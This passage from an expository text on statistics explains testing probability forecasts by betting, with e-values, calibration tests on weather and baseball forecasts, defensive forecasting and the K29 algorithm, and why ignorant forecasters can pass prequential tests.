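2. Skeptic buys s_n tickets. Each ticket costs p_n and pays 1 if the event happens. A negative s_n means that Skeptic sells tickets.
3. The outcome y_n arrives. It is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.
4. Skeptic's wealth becomes K_n = K_{n−1} + s_n(y_n − p_n).

Skeptic may use everything known so far to choose s_n, but must never risk letting their capital fall below zero, so s_n must lie between −K_{n−1}/(1 − p_n) and K_{n−1}/p_n.

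Suppose that each p_n is the true probability of the event given the past. Then y_n has expected value p_n, and

E[K_n | past] = K_{n−1} + s_n(p_n − p_n) = K_{n−1}.

Skeptic's wealth is therefore a test martingale, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The argument doesn't require independent outcomes or stable conditions. It also doesn't depend on how Forecaster chose the probabilities, or on what they would have said if earlier events had turned out differently.

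As with the coin, each bet corresponds to a rival probability q. If Skeptic chooses s_n = K_{n−1}(q − p_n)/(p_n(1 − p_n)), the bet multiplies the wealth by q/p_n when the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p_n) when it does not.

Suppose that Forecaster always says 70%, but the events are independent and happen only half the time. A Skeptic who uses q = 0.5 multiplies their wealth by 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 after each event and by 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 after each non-event. If 70% were right, these factors would average 0.7 × 0.71 + 0.3 × 1.67 = 1. With a true probability of 50%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by

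0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.087 per forecast,

so it reaches ln 20 = 3.0 after about 34 forecasts. Smaller errors take longer to detect. If the events happen 60% of the time, even the best bet, q = 0.6, needs about 133 forecasts, and the bet on 0.5 hardly grows at all.

### Three null hypotheses that are easy to confuse

"The forecasts are good" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own test.

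The null hypothesis in the game above is that every forecast is the true probability given all past information. That information has to include whatever Skeptic uses. If a coin has already landed under a cup, 50% is the right probability for anyone who has not looked, but a bettor who has looked will win every time.

A weaker null hypothesis is that the forecasts are calibrated, so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Vovk and colleagues point out that a forecaster who ignores useful information can still be perfectly calibrated. For example, someone whose forecast every day is the long-run frequency of rain can be calibrated without using any information about that day's weather.

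The third null hypothesis is that one of two forecasters scores no better than the other. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − y)², for which lower is better. Both forecasters may be badly wrong even if this hypothesis is true.

Suppose that a forecaster always says 50%, and the events strictly alternate between happening and not happening.

| Null hypothesis | True or false here? |
|---|---|
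| Each forecast is the true probability given the past | False, because the last outcome determines the next |
| The forecasts match the frequencies | True, because half of the events happen |
| A rival who always says 60% scores no better | True, with an average Brier score of 0.26 against 0.25 |
| A rival who knows the pattern scores no better | False, with an average Brier score of 0 against 0.25 |

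A bettor who expects the alternation and stakes everything on it doubles their wealth each round, and has 32 units after five.

Vovk similarly distinguishes three kinds of prediction in *Predictions as statements and decisions*. Some are statements about reality, which testing can refute. Others aim only to match observed frequencies. The third kind are decisions, which are neither true nor false, and people judge them by the losses they lead to.

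A bettor can also target calibration alone. Suppose Skeptic buys s_n = εK_{n−1} tickets in every round, where ε is a small positive number. The wealth after n rounds is the product of the factors 1 + ε(y_i − p_i). Since ln(1 + t) ≥ t − t² when t is between −1/2 and 1/2, a wealth of at most C implies that

average of (y_i − p_i) ≤ ln C/(εn) + ε.

With 10,000 forecasts and ε = 0.017, a wealth of at most 20 implies that the events happened at most 3.5 percentage points more often than forecast. This bound holds for every possible sequence, without any assumption about probabilities. To check the 70% forecasts separately, Skeptic can restrict the bets to forecasts close to 70%.

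### Calibration tests and what they found in weather forecasts

Many forecasts give a whole distribution, for example for tomorrow's temperature. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) tests such forecasts using the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability that the forecast gave to values up to the observed one. If the forecast gave an 80% chance to temperatures of at most 12 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 12, the PIT is 0.8. The PITs of calibrated forecasts are uniform, meaning spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecasts that are systematically too low produce too many high PITs, and forecast distributions that are too narrow produce too many PITs near 0 and 1.

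For one-step-ahead forecasts, the exact null hypothesis is that each new probability integral transform (PIT) is uniform between 0 and 1 given all the earlier PITs. This is a stronger condition than forecast probabilities matching observed frequencies. For a yes-or-no event with forecast probability p, the PIT is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 − p if the event does not happen, and between 1 − p and 1 if it does. If the event happens every other time and the forecaster always says 50%, the PITs alternate between the lower and upper half. They are evenly spread overall, but each one determines which half the next will fall in, so the null hypothesis is false.

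The null hypothesis is still weaker than the claim that the forecasts are the true distributions. Arnold and colleagues give an example in which tomorrow's value is normal with variance 1 around today's value. Every day the forecaster issues an equal mixture of this correct distribution and a copy shifted by one unit, up or down at random. The errors cancel out, so the PITs are uniform and independent. But a bettor who bets on the unshifted distribution gains about 0.11 in log wealth per forecast and reaches a wealth of 20 after about 27 forecasts.

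Any probability density f on the interval from 0 to 1 can serve as the bet. Its total area is 1, so f(PIT) is an e-value if the PIT is uniform. With f(z) = 2z, for example, a PIT of 0.8 multiplies the wealth by 1.6, and a PIT of 0.3 multiplies it by 0.6. Arnold and colleagues estimate f from the earlier PITs, either with a beta distribution or with a smoothed histogram. These bets depend only on how often each value has occurred, not on the order, so they would gain very little from the alternating events, even though the null hypothesis is false there.

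In a simulation, the outcomes were standard normal, and the forecasts had various errors in their mean and spread. With up to 360 forecasts and an alpha of 0.05, the e-value tests were about as powerful as classical tests if they could stop as soon as the e-value reached 20, but less powerful if only the final e-value counted. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of uniformity for a fixed sample, was better at detecting a wrong mean, while the e-value tests were better at detecting a wrong spread. 360 forecasts are too few to detect small errors reliably. If the forecast mean is off by a tenth of a standard deviation, even a bettor who knows this gains an average of only 0.005 in log wealth per forecast. Over 360 forecasts, that typically multiplies the bettor's wealth by about 6, well below the factor of 20 needed to reject the forecasts.

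Arnold and colleagues also tested forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and precipitation at 22 German weather stations from 2009 to March 2014. The forecasts came from a physical weather model, with a statistical correction fitted to data up to 2008. The tests found decisive evidence against calibration at many stations, and changes in the wealth over time often showed when the forecasts went wrong. On the island of Heligoland, temperatures were often higher than forecast. The evidence there grew in the first half of each year but not in the second, so the error was seasonal. The statistical correction used separate settings for April to September and October to March, which did not match this pattern.

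At Schwerin, the wealth from betting against the day-ahead wind forecasts passed 10 million at the end of 2011 and later fell almost to zero. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the bias changed direction at the end of 2011, so the two errors cancelled out and the PIT histogram for the whole period looked nearly uniform. The betting strategy had adapted to the earlier bias and lost wealth after the change. The rejection from 2011 still stands, and an adjuster chosen in advance, such as √x − 1, would have preserved an e-value of about 3,160.

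### Comparing two forecasters

Suppose an established forecaster, the incumbent, states the probability p_t, and a challenger states q_t. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) tests the null hypothesis that, at every time t, the incumbent's expected score is at least as good as the challenger's, given the information available when they made their forecasts.

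Under the Brier score, which forecast has the better expected score depends on whether the true probability is above or below the midpoint between them. If the incumbent forecasts 30% and the challenger 70%, the incumbent has the better expected score whenever the true probability is below 50%. The test therefore bets against the hypothesis that the probability is at most 50%. In general, with midpoint m and q_t above p_t, the bettor picks a probability π above m and multiplies the wealth by π/m if the event happens and by (1 − π)/(1 − m) if it does not. With forecasts of 30% and 70% and π = 0.6, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8, the same as in the bet against a fair coin. Setting π to the challenger's probability is usually too aggressive, because the truth often lies between the two forecasts. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulation, that choice had clearly less power than more moderate ones.

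The true probability at which two forecasts have the same expected score depends on the scoring rule. For forecasts of 50% and 90%, it is 70% under the Brier score but about 73% under the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. If the true probability is 72%, the 90% forecast has the better expected Brier score but the worse expected log score.

Henzi and Ziegel also checked how peeking affects an ordinary t-test of the score difference. With 600 forecasts and three looks before the final one, a nominal 5% test rejected 12% of the time when the two forecasters were equally good. The e-value test stayed within its error bound but had less power than a t-test without peeking.

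Rejecting Henzi and Ziegel's null hypothesis shows only that the challenger was better at some time. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, give the example of a challenger who is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on other days. The Sundays make the null hypothesis false, but few people would prefer the challenger. Choe and Ramdas therefore test a weaker null hypothesis: at every time t, the incumbent's expected score, averaged over all forecasts up to t, is at least as good as the challenger's. This hypothesis is true in the Sunday example.

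Let d_i be the challenger's lead in score on forecast i, and suppose that it never exceeds c/2 in either direction. The score for testing the weaker claim is

E_t = exp(λ(d_1 + … + d_t) − ψ(λ)V_t), with ψ(λ) = (−ln(1 − cλ) − cλ)/c².

V_t is the sum of the squared differences between each d_i and a prediction of it from earlier data, such as the average lead so far. The researcher chooses λ between 0 and 1/c in advance, or mixes over several values. Subtracting from each d_i its expected value given the past turns the formula into a test supermartingale. Under the null hypothesis, these expected values never add up to more than zero, so E_t never exceeds the test supermartingale and is therefore an e-process. E_t may not be a supermartingale itself, because a challenger who starts badly may then do better for a while, even though the null hypothesis remains true.

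Choe and Ramdas compared two sets of forecasts for 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, one from the website FiveThirtyEight and one derived from bookmakers' closing odds. The e-value against the claim that the bookmakers were no better on average was 2,979. After the last game, the 95% confidence sequence put their average lead in Brier score between 0.0006 and 0.0027. This is a small difference, about what a forecaster would lose by missing the true probability by 2.5 to 5 percentage points. The result does not show why the bookmakers did better. They may have had better methods or, since these are closing odds, later news.

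A test can reject one of the two null hypotheses but not the other on the same data. Both pairs of researchers compared rain forecasts for Frankfurt airport from a flexible statistical method and a simple logistic model. Henzi and Ziegel tested the claim that the simple model was at least as good every day, and obtained an e-value of about 160 billion against it. Choe and Ramdas tested the claim that the simple model was at least as good on average, and did not find enough evidence to reject it. Their claim is weaker, and therefore harder to refute, because it includes more distributions. Their result does not show that the two methods were equally good. The flexible method had the better Brier score, 0.109 against 0.114, and a standard fixed-sample test gave a p-value of 0.02.

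### Wealth as a difference in log score

A rival's probabilities can also serve directly as bets against Forecaster. If the rival gives probability q_i(y_i) to the outcome that occurs and Forecaster gives it p_i(y_i), the wealth is multiplied by q_i(y_i)/p_i(y_i). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln K_n = [ln q_1(y_1) + … + ln q_n(y_n)] − [ln p_1(y_1) + … + ln p_n(y_n)].

The log wealth equals the rival's total log score minus Forecaster's. A rival who leads by 3.0 has therefore turned 1 unit into 20, which rejects Forecaster's probabilities at the 5% level. In the first example, the growth of 0.087 per forecast is the difference between the expected log scores of the 50% and 70% forecasts.

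Choe and Ramdas list the chances that FiveThirtyEight and the bookmakers gave the Washington Nationals in the seven games of the 2019 World Series. The last column shows the wealth of someone who uses the bookmakers' probabilities to bet against FiveThirtyEight's.

| Game | FiveThirtyEight | Bookmakers | Did the Nationals win? | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.9% | 34.9% | yes | 0.92 |
| 2 | 41.0% | 37.7% | yes | 0.85 |
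| 3 | 52.7% | 41.0% | no | 1.06 |
| 4 | 58.7% | 50.7% | no | 1.26 |
| 5 | 37.3% | 33.7% | no | 1.33 |
| 6 | 40.5% | 37.4% | yes | 1.23 |
| 7 | 48.5% | 43.1% | yes | 1.09 |

The total log scores are −5.50 for the bookmakers and −5.59 for FiveThirtyEight, which gives a likelihood ratio of e^0.09 = 1.09 in the bookmakers' favor. Seven games are too few to prove that either forecaster is better. An imaginary fan in the same list, who gave the Nationals between 60% and 80% in every game, would have turned 1 unit into 1.21 against the bookmakers.

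This wealth tests whether Forecaster's probabilities are true, not whether the rival has the better expected score. Suppose that Forecaster always says 30%, the rival always says 70%, and the true probability is 50%. Their expected log scores are equal, but each bet multiplies the rival's wealth by 7/3 or 3/7 with equal probability, which averages 1.38. Because this average exceeds 1, the wealth is not an e-value for the claim that the rival is no better. The log wealth is a random walk with steps of ±0.85, so it is certain to reach both 3.0 and −3.0 eventually. The rival's test of Forecaster and Forecaster's test of the rival, which uses the opposite bets, will therefore both reject at some point, and both will be correct because both forecasts are wrong.

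### Forecasts several steps ahead

If a forecaster predicts the weather two days ahead, Skeptic has to bet on Thursday's weather on Tuesday, before Monday's bet on Wednesday's weather has been settled. Skeptic cannot reinvest money that is still at stake, so a single running product no longer works.

The usual solution for forecasts h days ahead is to split them into h streams, each containing every h-th forecast, so that each bet is settled before the next one in its stream begins. Each stream has its own running product, and the score is the average of the h products. This average is an e-value at any time fixed in advance, but not at every stopping time.

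Suppose that Monday's forecast gives a 50% chance of rain on Wednesday, which is correct given what anyone knows on Monday. A bet on rain turns 1 unit into 1.5 if it rains and 0.5 if it doesn't. By Tuesday, the weather map shows whether it will rain. If Wednesday will be dry, the bettor stops on Tuesday, before the bet settles, and reports a score of 1. Otherwise, they wait and report 1.5. The reported score averages 1.25. As in the earlier examples with coarser filtrations, the decision to stop uses information that arrives between the forecast and the outcome.

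Arnold and colleagues show that the score is valid if the bettor waits for all open bets to settle before reporting it. Someone who wants to reject immediately needs a stricter threshold. Henzi and Ziegel require a score that would stay above 1/alpha however the open bets turn out. With the open bet above, this means 40 instead of 20, because the bet could halve the score. Under another rule, from Arnold and colleagues, the tester rejects when the average of the streams' highest values so far reaches (e × ln h)/alpha, where h is the number of days ahead being forecast. At an alpha of 0.05, this is about 38 for forecasts two days ahead and 87 for five. In their later work on adjusters, Choe and Ramdas shrink each stream's peak and average the results, which gives an e-value at any stopping time.

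All of these methods lose power because averaging streams does not accumulate evidence as multiplication does. Henzi and Ziegel compared two logistic models for rain at Frankfurt. Both use an ensemble, a set of runs of one weather model from slightly different starting conditions, but only the fuller model takes into account how much the runs disagree. The e-values and p-values in the table are for the claim that the simpler model is at least as good, as each test defines it.

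| Days ahead | Brier score, fuller model | Brier score, simpler model | E-value | P-value, fixed-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.114 | 2,400 | 0.000003 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.122 | 250 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.127 | 0.132 | 27 | 0.000005 |
| 4 | 0.144 | 0.147 | 5.5 | 0.00006 |
| 5 | 0.161 | 0.163 | 3.2 | 0.005 |

The fuller model's lead changes little with the forecast horizon, but the e-value falls from 2,400 to 3.2. Henzi and Ziegel attribute the fall to the less powerful way of combining the e-values, and a rough calculation supports this. Five days ahead, each stream has a fifth of the roughly 1,800 forecasts, so its log wealth should grow about a fifth as much. That implies an e-value of about 4.7, the fifth root of 2,400, which is not far from the observed 3.2.

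### What a rejection tells the user

A high score in the game means that someone with the information Skeptic used could have made money at the odds implied by Forecaster's probabilities. Such forecasts can still be useful. FiveThirtyEight's average Brier score was at most 0.0027 worse than the bookmakers', while the score for a constant forecast of 50% was at least 0.007 worse.

The score also does not show how to correct the forecaster's probabilities, because a bettor can profit from a rival probability that is also wrong. To correct them, a user has to look at the pattern of errors, for example in a histogram of the PITs.

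When a forecast covers many quantities at once, even the histogram can be hard to interpret. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, recommend reducing such a forecast to simple summaries and testing each one separately. For a map of wind speeds over Europe, the summaries could be the average over the map and the variance between places. A rejection then shows which feature the forecasts get wrong, although the researcher has to allow for the number of summaries tested.

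A rejection also doesn't show how well the forecasts will do next. At the end of 2011, the evidence against the Schwerin wind forecasts was overwhelming. The bias then changed direction, so correcting for the bias seen up to that point would have made the later forecasts worse.

A low score may mean only that Skeptic's bets missed a pattern, as the calibration bets would miss the pattern in the alternating events. Forecaster may also have known how Skeptic would bet and chosen probabilities that would pass the test.

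## How a forecaster without knowledge can pass the test

A forecaster who knows how Skeptic will bet can often choose probabilities against which Skeptic never gains, whatever happens. This requires no knowledge of what produces the outcomes. So although a betting test can refute stated probabilities, passing it need not mean that the forecaster has such knowledge.

### Agreement as a hypothesis and as a target

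Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that true probabilities are calibrated in the long run. If the true chance of rain is 70% on infinitely many days, then with probability 1 the share of those days on which it rains approaches 70%. So if forecasts stay uncalibrated, a tester can reject the claim that they are the true probabilities.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra instead treated calibration as a target. In 1998 they proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can use a random device to pick forecasts and, for every possible sequence of outcomes, end up calibrated with probability 1 over the device's draws. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) compare the two results in *A Nonmanipulable Test*. The expert and the ignorant forecaster both pass the calibration test, so the test does not distinguish them.

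A forecaster who only needs the average forecast to match the overall frequency of the event can do this easily, without knowing what will happen next. They say 0% on the first day, and after that 100% if the event happened the day before and 0% if it did not. The forecasts then add up to the number of events up to the day before, which differs from the full count by at most 1. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) derives this rule by requiring only that each forecast correct the error accumulated so far. If the events strictly alternate, starting with one that happens, every forecast is completely wrong, yet the forecaster meets the target. Someone who correctly gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance does worse by this measure, because the number of heads in 10,000 tosses has a standard deviation of 50.

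Perdomo and Recht also describe a target that a forecaster can meet without looking at any outcomes. Suppose that each day's forecast is a temperature that the actual temperature should stay below 90% of the time. A forecaster can meet this target by naming an impossibly high temperature on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth.

### The defensive forecasting theorem

Calibration at every level of the forecast is harder to achieve. Vovk and colleagues show how to reach it, in a slightly weakened form, without a random device. They change the order of moves in the game between Forecaster and Skeptic. Before each forecast, Skeptic now announces a function S that states how many tickets they will buy at each possible probability p. With the outcome y equal to 1 or 0 as before, Skeptic gains

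S(p) × (y − p).

By the theorem, if S is continuous, Forecaster can always choose a p at which this gain is zero or negative for both outcomes. Because S is continuous, it must be zero at some p, positive everywhere, or negative everywhere.

- If S(p) = 0 for some p, Forecaster states that p, and Skeptic buys nothing.
- If S is positive everywhere, Forecaster says 1. Skeptic pays the full price of 1 for tickets that pay at most 1.
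- If S is negative everywhere, Forecaster says 0. Skeptic sells tickets for nothing and has to pay out if the event happens.

Suppose Skeptic announces S(p) = 3 − 5p. At a forecast of 50%, Skeptic would buy half a ticket for 0.25 and gain 0.25 if the event happened. At 80%, Skeptic would sell one ticket and gain 0.8 if it did not happen. Forecaster says 60%, where S is zero, so Skeptic's wealth stays the same. If Skeptic instead announced S(p) = 2 − p, which is positive at every probability, Forecaster would say 100%. Skeptic would then buy one ticket for 1 and either break even or lose 1.

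Forecaster can repeat this in every round, so Skeptic's wealth never rises above its starting value of 1. The proof makes no assumption about the outcomes, so the result holds even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast.

To get calibrated forecasts from the theorem, we must give Skeptic bets that would make money from any lack of calibration. Skeptic splits its starting capital of 1 among many accounts. It uses one account to buy tickets when the forecast is near 70% and another to sell them there, with similar pairs at other levels. The number of tickets falls gradually as the forecast moves away from the account's level, which keeps the total bet continuous. Since the total capital never exceeds 1 and no account can go below zero, no account can grow beyond 1. The events given about 70% must therefore happen about 70% of the time, provided there are enough of them.

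The defensive forecaster is safer than an expert who states the true probabilities, because it never lets Skeptic's wealth reach 20. With the expert, there is still up to a 5% chance that this happens at some point.

The idea goes back to 1976, when Leonid Levin studied tests that score every pair of a distribution and an outcome. The expected score under each distribution is at most 1, so the score is an e-value for that distribution. Vovk credits Levin with the result that, under a mild continuity condition, some distribution scores at most 1 on every outcome. Levin applied this to a universal test, for which no program can compute the distribution, whereas in the betting game a simple numerical search finds the forecast.

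### Why the bets must be continuous

In 1985 David Oakes and Dawid showed that no deterministic method can be exactly calibrated on every sequence. In Dawid's example, the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so forecasts below 50% are always too low and all others are always too high.

A Skeptic can beat Forecaster by buying tickets when the forecast is below 50% and selling them otherwise, each time trading a number equal to a tenth of their current wealth. If every outcome favours Skeptic's bet, their wealth grows by at least 5% each round and rises from 1 to 20 within 62 rounds. Forecaster can't prevent this because the number of tickets jumps from positive to negative at 50%, so no forecast makes it zero.

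If the bets are continuous, Forecaster's probabilities in Dawid's example approach 50%, some slightly below it and some slightly above. Vovk and colleagues point out that someone who sees the forecasts to only a limited number of decimal places would notice nothing wrong, because all the forecasts look like 50% and about half of the events happen. They conjecture that every natural result of classical probability theory leads to a continuous betting strategy. If so, the continuity condition excludes few tests that a statistician would want to use.

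Forecaster can also handle jumps in Skeptic's strategy by choosing forecasts at random. Suppose Forecaster announces 49.9% or 50.1% with equal probability, and the outcome cannot depend on which one is chosen. Skeptic buys one ticket when the forecast is below 50% and sells one when it is above. Whether or not the event happens, one of the two forecasts gives Skeptic a gain of 0.501 and the other a loss of 0.499, so the average gain is only 0.001. Even with the best stake, Skeptic would typically need about 1.5 million rounds to turn a capital of 1 into 20.

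Forecaster can prevent this slow growth by moving the two forecasts closer together over time. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, proves that an arbitrarily small amount of randomness is enough in general, and that Skeptic can then make a large gain only if the random draws look nonrandom. But the distance between the possible forecasts must keep shrinking. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, shows that if it stays above some fixed Δ, there are outcomes for which the average calibration error keeps returning to about Δ/4 or more. For forecasts in whole percentages, this is a quarter of a percentage point, which few users would mind but which is enough for Skeptic to become rich over many rounds.

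### The K29 algorithm

Vovk and colleagues turned the calibration bets into a short program called K29, which adapts a 1929 proof by Andrei Kolmogorov. Before forecast n, the program calculates

S_n(p) = Σ exp(−(p − p_i)²/(4σ²)) × (y_i − p_i),

where the sum runs over all earlier forecasts p_i and outcomes y_i. Each past error y_i − p_i counts more if the forecast p_i was close to p. With σ = 0.01, an error made two percentage points away has 37% of the full weight, and one made five points away has almost none. The program then looks for a p at which the sum is zero.

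For example, suppose that events given a 49% chance have so far happened two more times than their forecasts add up to, and events given a 51% chance one time fewer. The sum is then positive at 49% and negative at 51%. K29 outputs 50.7%, where the two errors cancel out and the sum is zero.

In a simulation, Vovk and colleagues compared K29 with Laplace's rule, which forecasts roughly the share of ones so far. On 1,000 random digits, with zeros and ones equally likely, the two methods gave nearly identical forecasts. The researchers then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29's forecasts dropped fairly quickly after the zeros began and rose again after the ones began, though they stayed around 50% for a while. Laplace's rule reacts much more slowly because it gives every past digit equal weight. Its forecast is still about 25% after the 1,000 zeros and only about 50% after the 1,000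 ones.

K29 can also use other information, such as today's air pressure, by giving more weight to past errors from similar days. If K29's input includes whether the day's number is odd or even, its forecasts will come to match an alternating sequence. Without this information, a forecaster can say 50% forever and still be calibrated on that sequence. The theorem doesn't show which information might matter, so someone has to decide that.

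### Manipulable tests

Olszewski and Sandroni define the problem for tests in general. Before the first outcome, the forecaster announces a theory, which gives the probability of the next event after every possible sequence of past outcomes. A test specifies which sequences of outcomes lead to the rejection of each theory. It controls the type I error at 5% if each theory, when true, has at most a 5% chance of being rejected.

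A test is manipulable if a forecaster with no knowledge of the process can pass it with high probability on every possible sequence by drawing a theory at random from a suitable distribution. A test is prequential if its verdict depends only on the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way, not on what the forecaster would have said after other outcomes. Calibration tests are prequential. So is the rule that rejects when Skeptic's wealth reaches 20, if Skeptic's bets depend only on past forecasts and outcomes.

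Several researchers proved between 2003 and 2008 that prequential tests are manipulable if they control the type I error, meaning that a forecaster can pass them without knowing the true process. The test can be viewed as a game in which an opponent chooses the process. Because the test controls the type I error, a forecaster who knew the opponent's choice could announce that process and pass with probability 95%. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that, in suitable games, a player who has a good reply to every known choice also has a single random strategy that does equally well, or nearly so, without knowing the choice. In this game, that strategy passes with probability close to 95% against every process, including one that always produces the same fixed sequence.

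Some tests of whole theories do not meet the conditions of the minimax theorem. But Olszewski and Sandroni prove that a test is manipulable if, whenever it accepts a theory, it does so after a finite number of outcomes. This includes every test with a fixed end date, so a tester who has to decide after 1,000 outcomes cannot prevent manipulation, even by demanding the forecaster's whole theory in advance.

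If informed and uninformed forecasters both pass about 95% of the time, a pass leaves the odds that a forecaster is informed almost unchanged. This problem arises only with forecasters who set out to pass. The test can still detect honest mistakes, such as the seasonal errors in the German temperature forecasts, because nobody designed those forecasts to pass it.

### A test that needs the whole theory

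Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that no random choice of theories can manipulate. A simplified version has a type I error of at most 1/32. The tester lists all infinite sequences that contain only finitely many ones. The first might be all zeros, and the second a one followed by zeros. For the i-th sequence on the list, the tester finds the shortest opening stretch such that, under the theory, the outcomes have a probability of at most 1/2^(5+i) of beginning with this stretch but later departing from the listed sequence. The test rejects the theory if the outcomes do so for any sequence on the list.

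If the theory is a fair coin, the test rejects when the outcomes begin with six zeros and a one comes later, which has probability 1/64. It also rejects when they begin with a one followed by six zeros and another one comes later, which has probability 1/128. The probabilities for the whole list add up to at most 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/32. The same calculation bounds the error for any other theory.

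Suppose that an ignorant forecaster draws a theory at random. For each theory, some finite number of opening zeros is enough for rejection once a one follows. So some number, say 1,000, is enough for 99% of the theories the forecaster might draw. If the outcomes begin with 1,000 zeros and a one comes later, the forecaster fails with probability at least 99%. Such a sequence exists for every way of drawing theories, so no way of drawing them is safe on all sequences.

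This test is not prequential, because the tester has to know how much probability the theory assigns to zeros forever rather than to zeros eventually followed by a one. That probability depends on forecasts for records that may never occur, and a weather service that states one probability a day does not provide those forecasts.

The test also guarantees only that an ignorant forecaster can fail on some sequences, and these may be very unlikely. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that, for any test that controls the type I error and any finite list of processes, an ignorant forecaster can pass with nearly the same probability as a true expert, whichever process on the list generates the data. They do not claim that a theory that passes their test is close to the truth, and they do not confidently recommend using it.

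### Secret tests and informed rivals

A tester might instead keep the test secret. Suppose they draw one of 100 betting strategies at random, and each strategy stops betting when its wealth reaches 20. If the bets are continuous, a forecaster who knows the list but not the draw can choose forecasts that keep the average wealth of all 100 strategies from ever exceeding 1. At most 5 of the strategies can then ever reach 20, so the chosen strategy rejects the forecasts with probability at most 5% for any sequence of outcomes that does not depend on the draw.

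Olszewski and Sandroni prove a similar result for random prequential tests in general. Secrecy helps more if the forecaster does not know which tests are on the list, because no forecaster can manipulate all prequential tests at once. A tester who relies on this has to invent a test the forecaster did not anticipate, and cannot publish it beforehand.

A test can also compare the forecaster with a rival who knows the true probabilities. By the log-score identity, the likelihood ratio between two forecasters is the wealth of one who bets against the other. An ignorant forecaster who bets against the true probabilities has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying their wealth by 20, while the informed rival gains as long as the two keep disagreeing by enough. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) recounts a proof by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that a likelihood-ratio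 test of this kind either identifies the informed forecaster or finds that the other's forecasts were close to the informed one's. Both have to announce their forecasts at the same time, since otherwise the ignorant one could copy.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky ask when such a comparison can reach a verdict without any risk of choosing the wrong forecaster. Sometimes it must remain undecided. For example, if one forecaster says 60% on the first day, the other says 50%, and they agree from then on, the likelihood ratio stays at 1.2 or 0.8 forever. A certain verdict is possible when each forecaster gives probability 0 to the kind of sequence that the other expects. The comparison also requires an informed rival, because one of two ignorant forecasters can still win.

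### Contracts that experts accept

A tester could also let forecasters decide whether to take the test. Suppose a contract pays 1 unit for a theory and charges a penalty of 10 if the test rejects it. With a type I error of 5%, an expert expects to gain 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and accepts. If the test is manipulable, an ignorant forecaster can be sure of nearly the same expected gain and also accepts. If it is nonmanipulable, the ignorant forecaster's expected gain on the worst sequence is close to 1 − 10 = −9. Olszewski and Sandroni show that a contract with a nonmanipulable test keeps out ignorant forecasters who judge it by the worst case, but it may attract more optimistic ones.

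In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) get a different result by changing what expertise means. If experts only know probabilities, any contract that all experts accept is also acceptable to a charlatan, whatever the charlatan believes. But if experts know how to find out more, a contract can separate experts from charlatans to some extent.

In their example, there are two possible models. One gives the first of two outcomes probability 3/4, and the other gives it probability 1/4. Only an expert can run a pilot study, which costs 5 units and identifies the right model with probability 3/4. Suppose that under the contract the forecaster receives 38 units, names the outcome they consider less likely, and pays 80 if it occurs. A charlatan who considers the models equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, so their expected payoff is 38 − 40 = −2 and they refuse.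 An expert who starts with the same belief can run the study and name the outcome that is less likely under the model it indicates. That outcome occurs with probability 3/8, so the expert's expected payoff is 38 − 30 − 5 = 3 and they accept.

The contract screens out only some charlatans. With these numbers, a charlatan refuses only if they put the probability of the outcome between 47.5% and 52.5%. One who is confident in either model accepts, with or without good reason. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that if every expert accepts a contract, a charlatan with certain beliefs will accept it too. The tester also has to know roughly how much the experts can learn and what learning costs them.

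### Forecasts that correct past errors

The same theorems help a forecaster who wants to be calibrated. Perdomo and Recht argue that a forecaster can make useful forecasts by correcting past errors, without any theory of what produces the outcomes. They measure usefulness by regret, the total loss from acting on the forecasts minus the total loss from the best single action chosen in hindsight.

Defensive forecasting can keep the total loss from acting on the forecasts close to what one would expect if the forecasts were true. It can do the same for the loss from each fixed action. If the forecasts were true, the expected loss from acting on them would be no higher than that of any fixed action, so acting on them is almost as good as the best fixed action on the actual outcomes. The regret, which is the total loss from acting on the forecasts minus that of the best fixed action, is at most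 2B√(2T) after T decisions, where B is the most that the outcome can change the loss from any one action. With B = 1 and 10,000 decisions, this bound is 283 in total, or 0.028 per decision. The result requires the effect of the outcome on the loss to vary continuously with the forecast, so it does not directly cover choices that flip at a threshold, such as taking an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50%.

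Forecaster can also compete with other forecasters. Suppose Skeptic has put 0.75 units in an account for a rival who says 80% and 0.25 units in one for a rival who says 40%, and bets each account according to its rival's probability. The two bets cancel out if Forecaster states the average weighted by money, 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. The accounts change to 0.86 and 0.14 if the event happens and to 0.5 each if it does not, so the total is 1 in both cases.

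If N rivals start with equal shares of one unit, no account can grow from 1/N to more than 1. By the log-score identity, no rival's total log score can exceed Forecaster's by more than ln N. With ten rivals, the limit is 2.3, however many forecasts there are. Perdomo and Recht derive the same bound, and one half as large for the Brier score. A forecaster who sees the ten rivals' forecasts first can therefore do almost as well as the best of them without any knowledge of their own.

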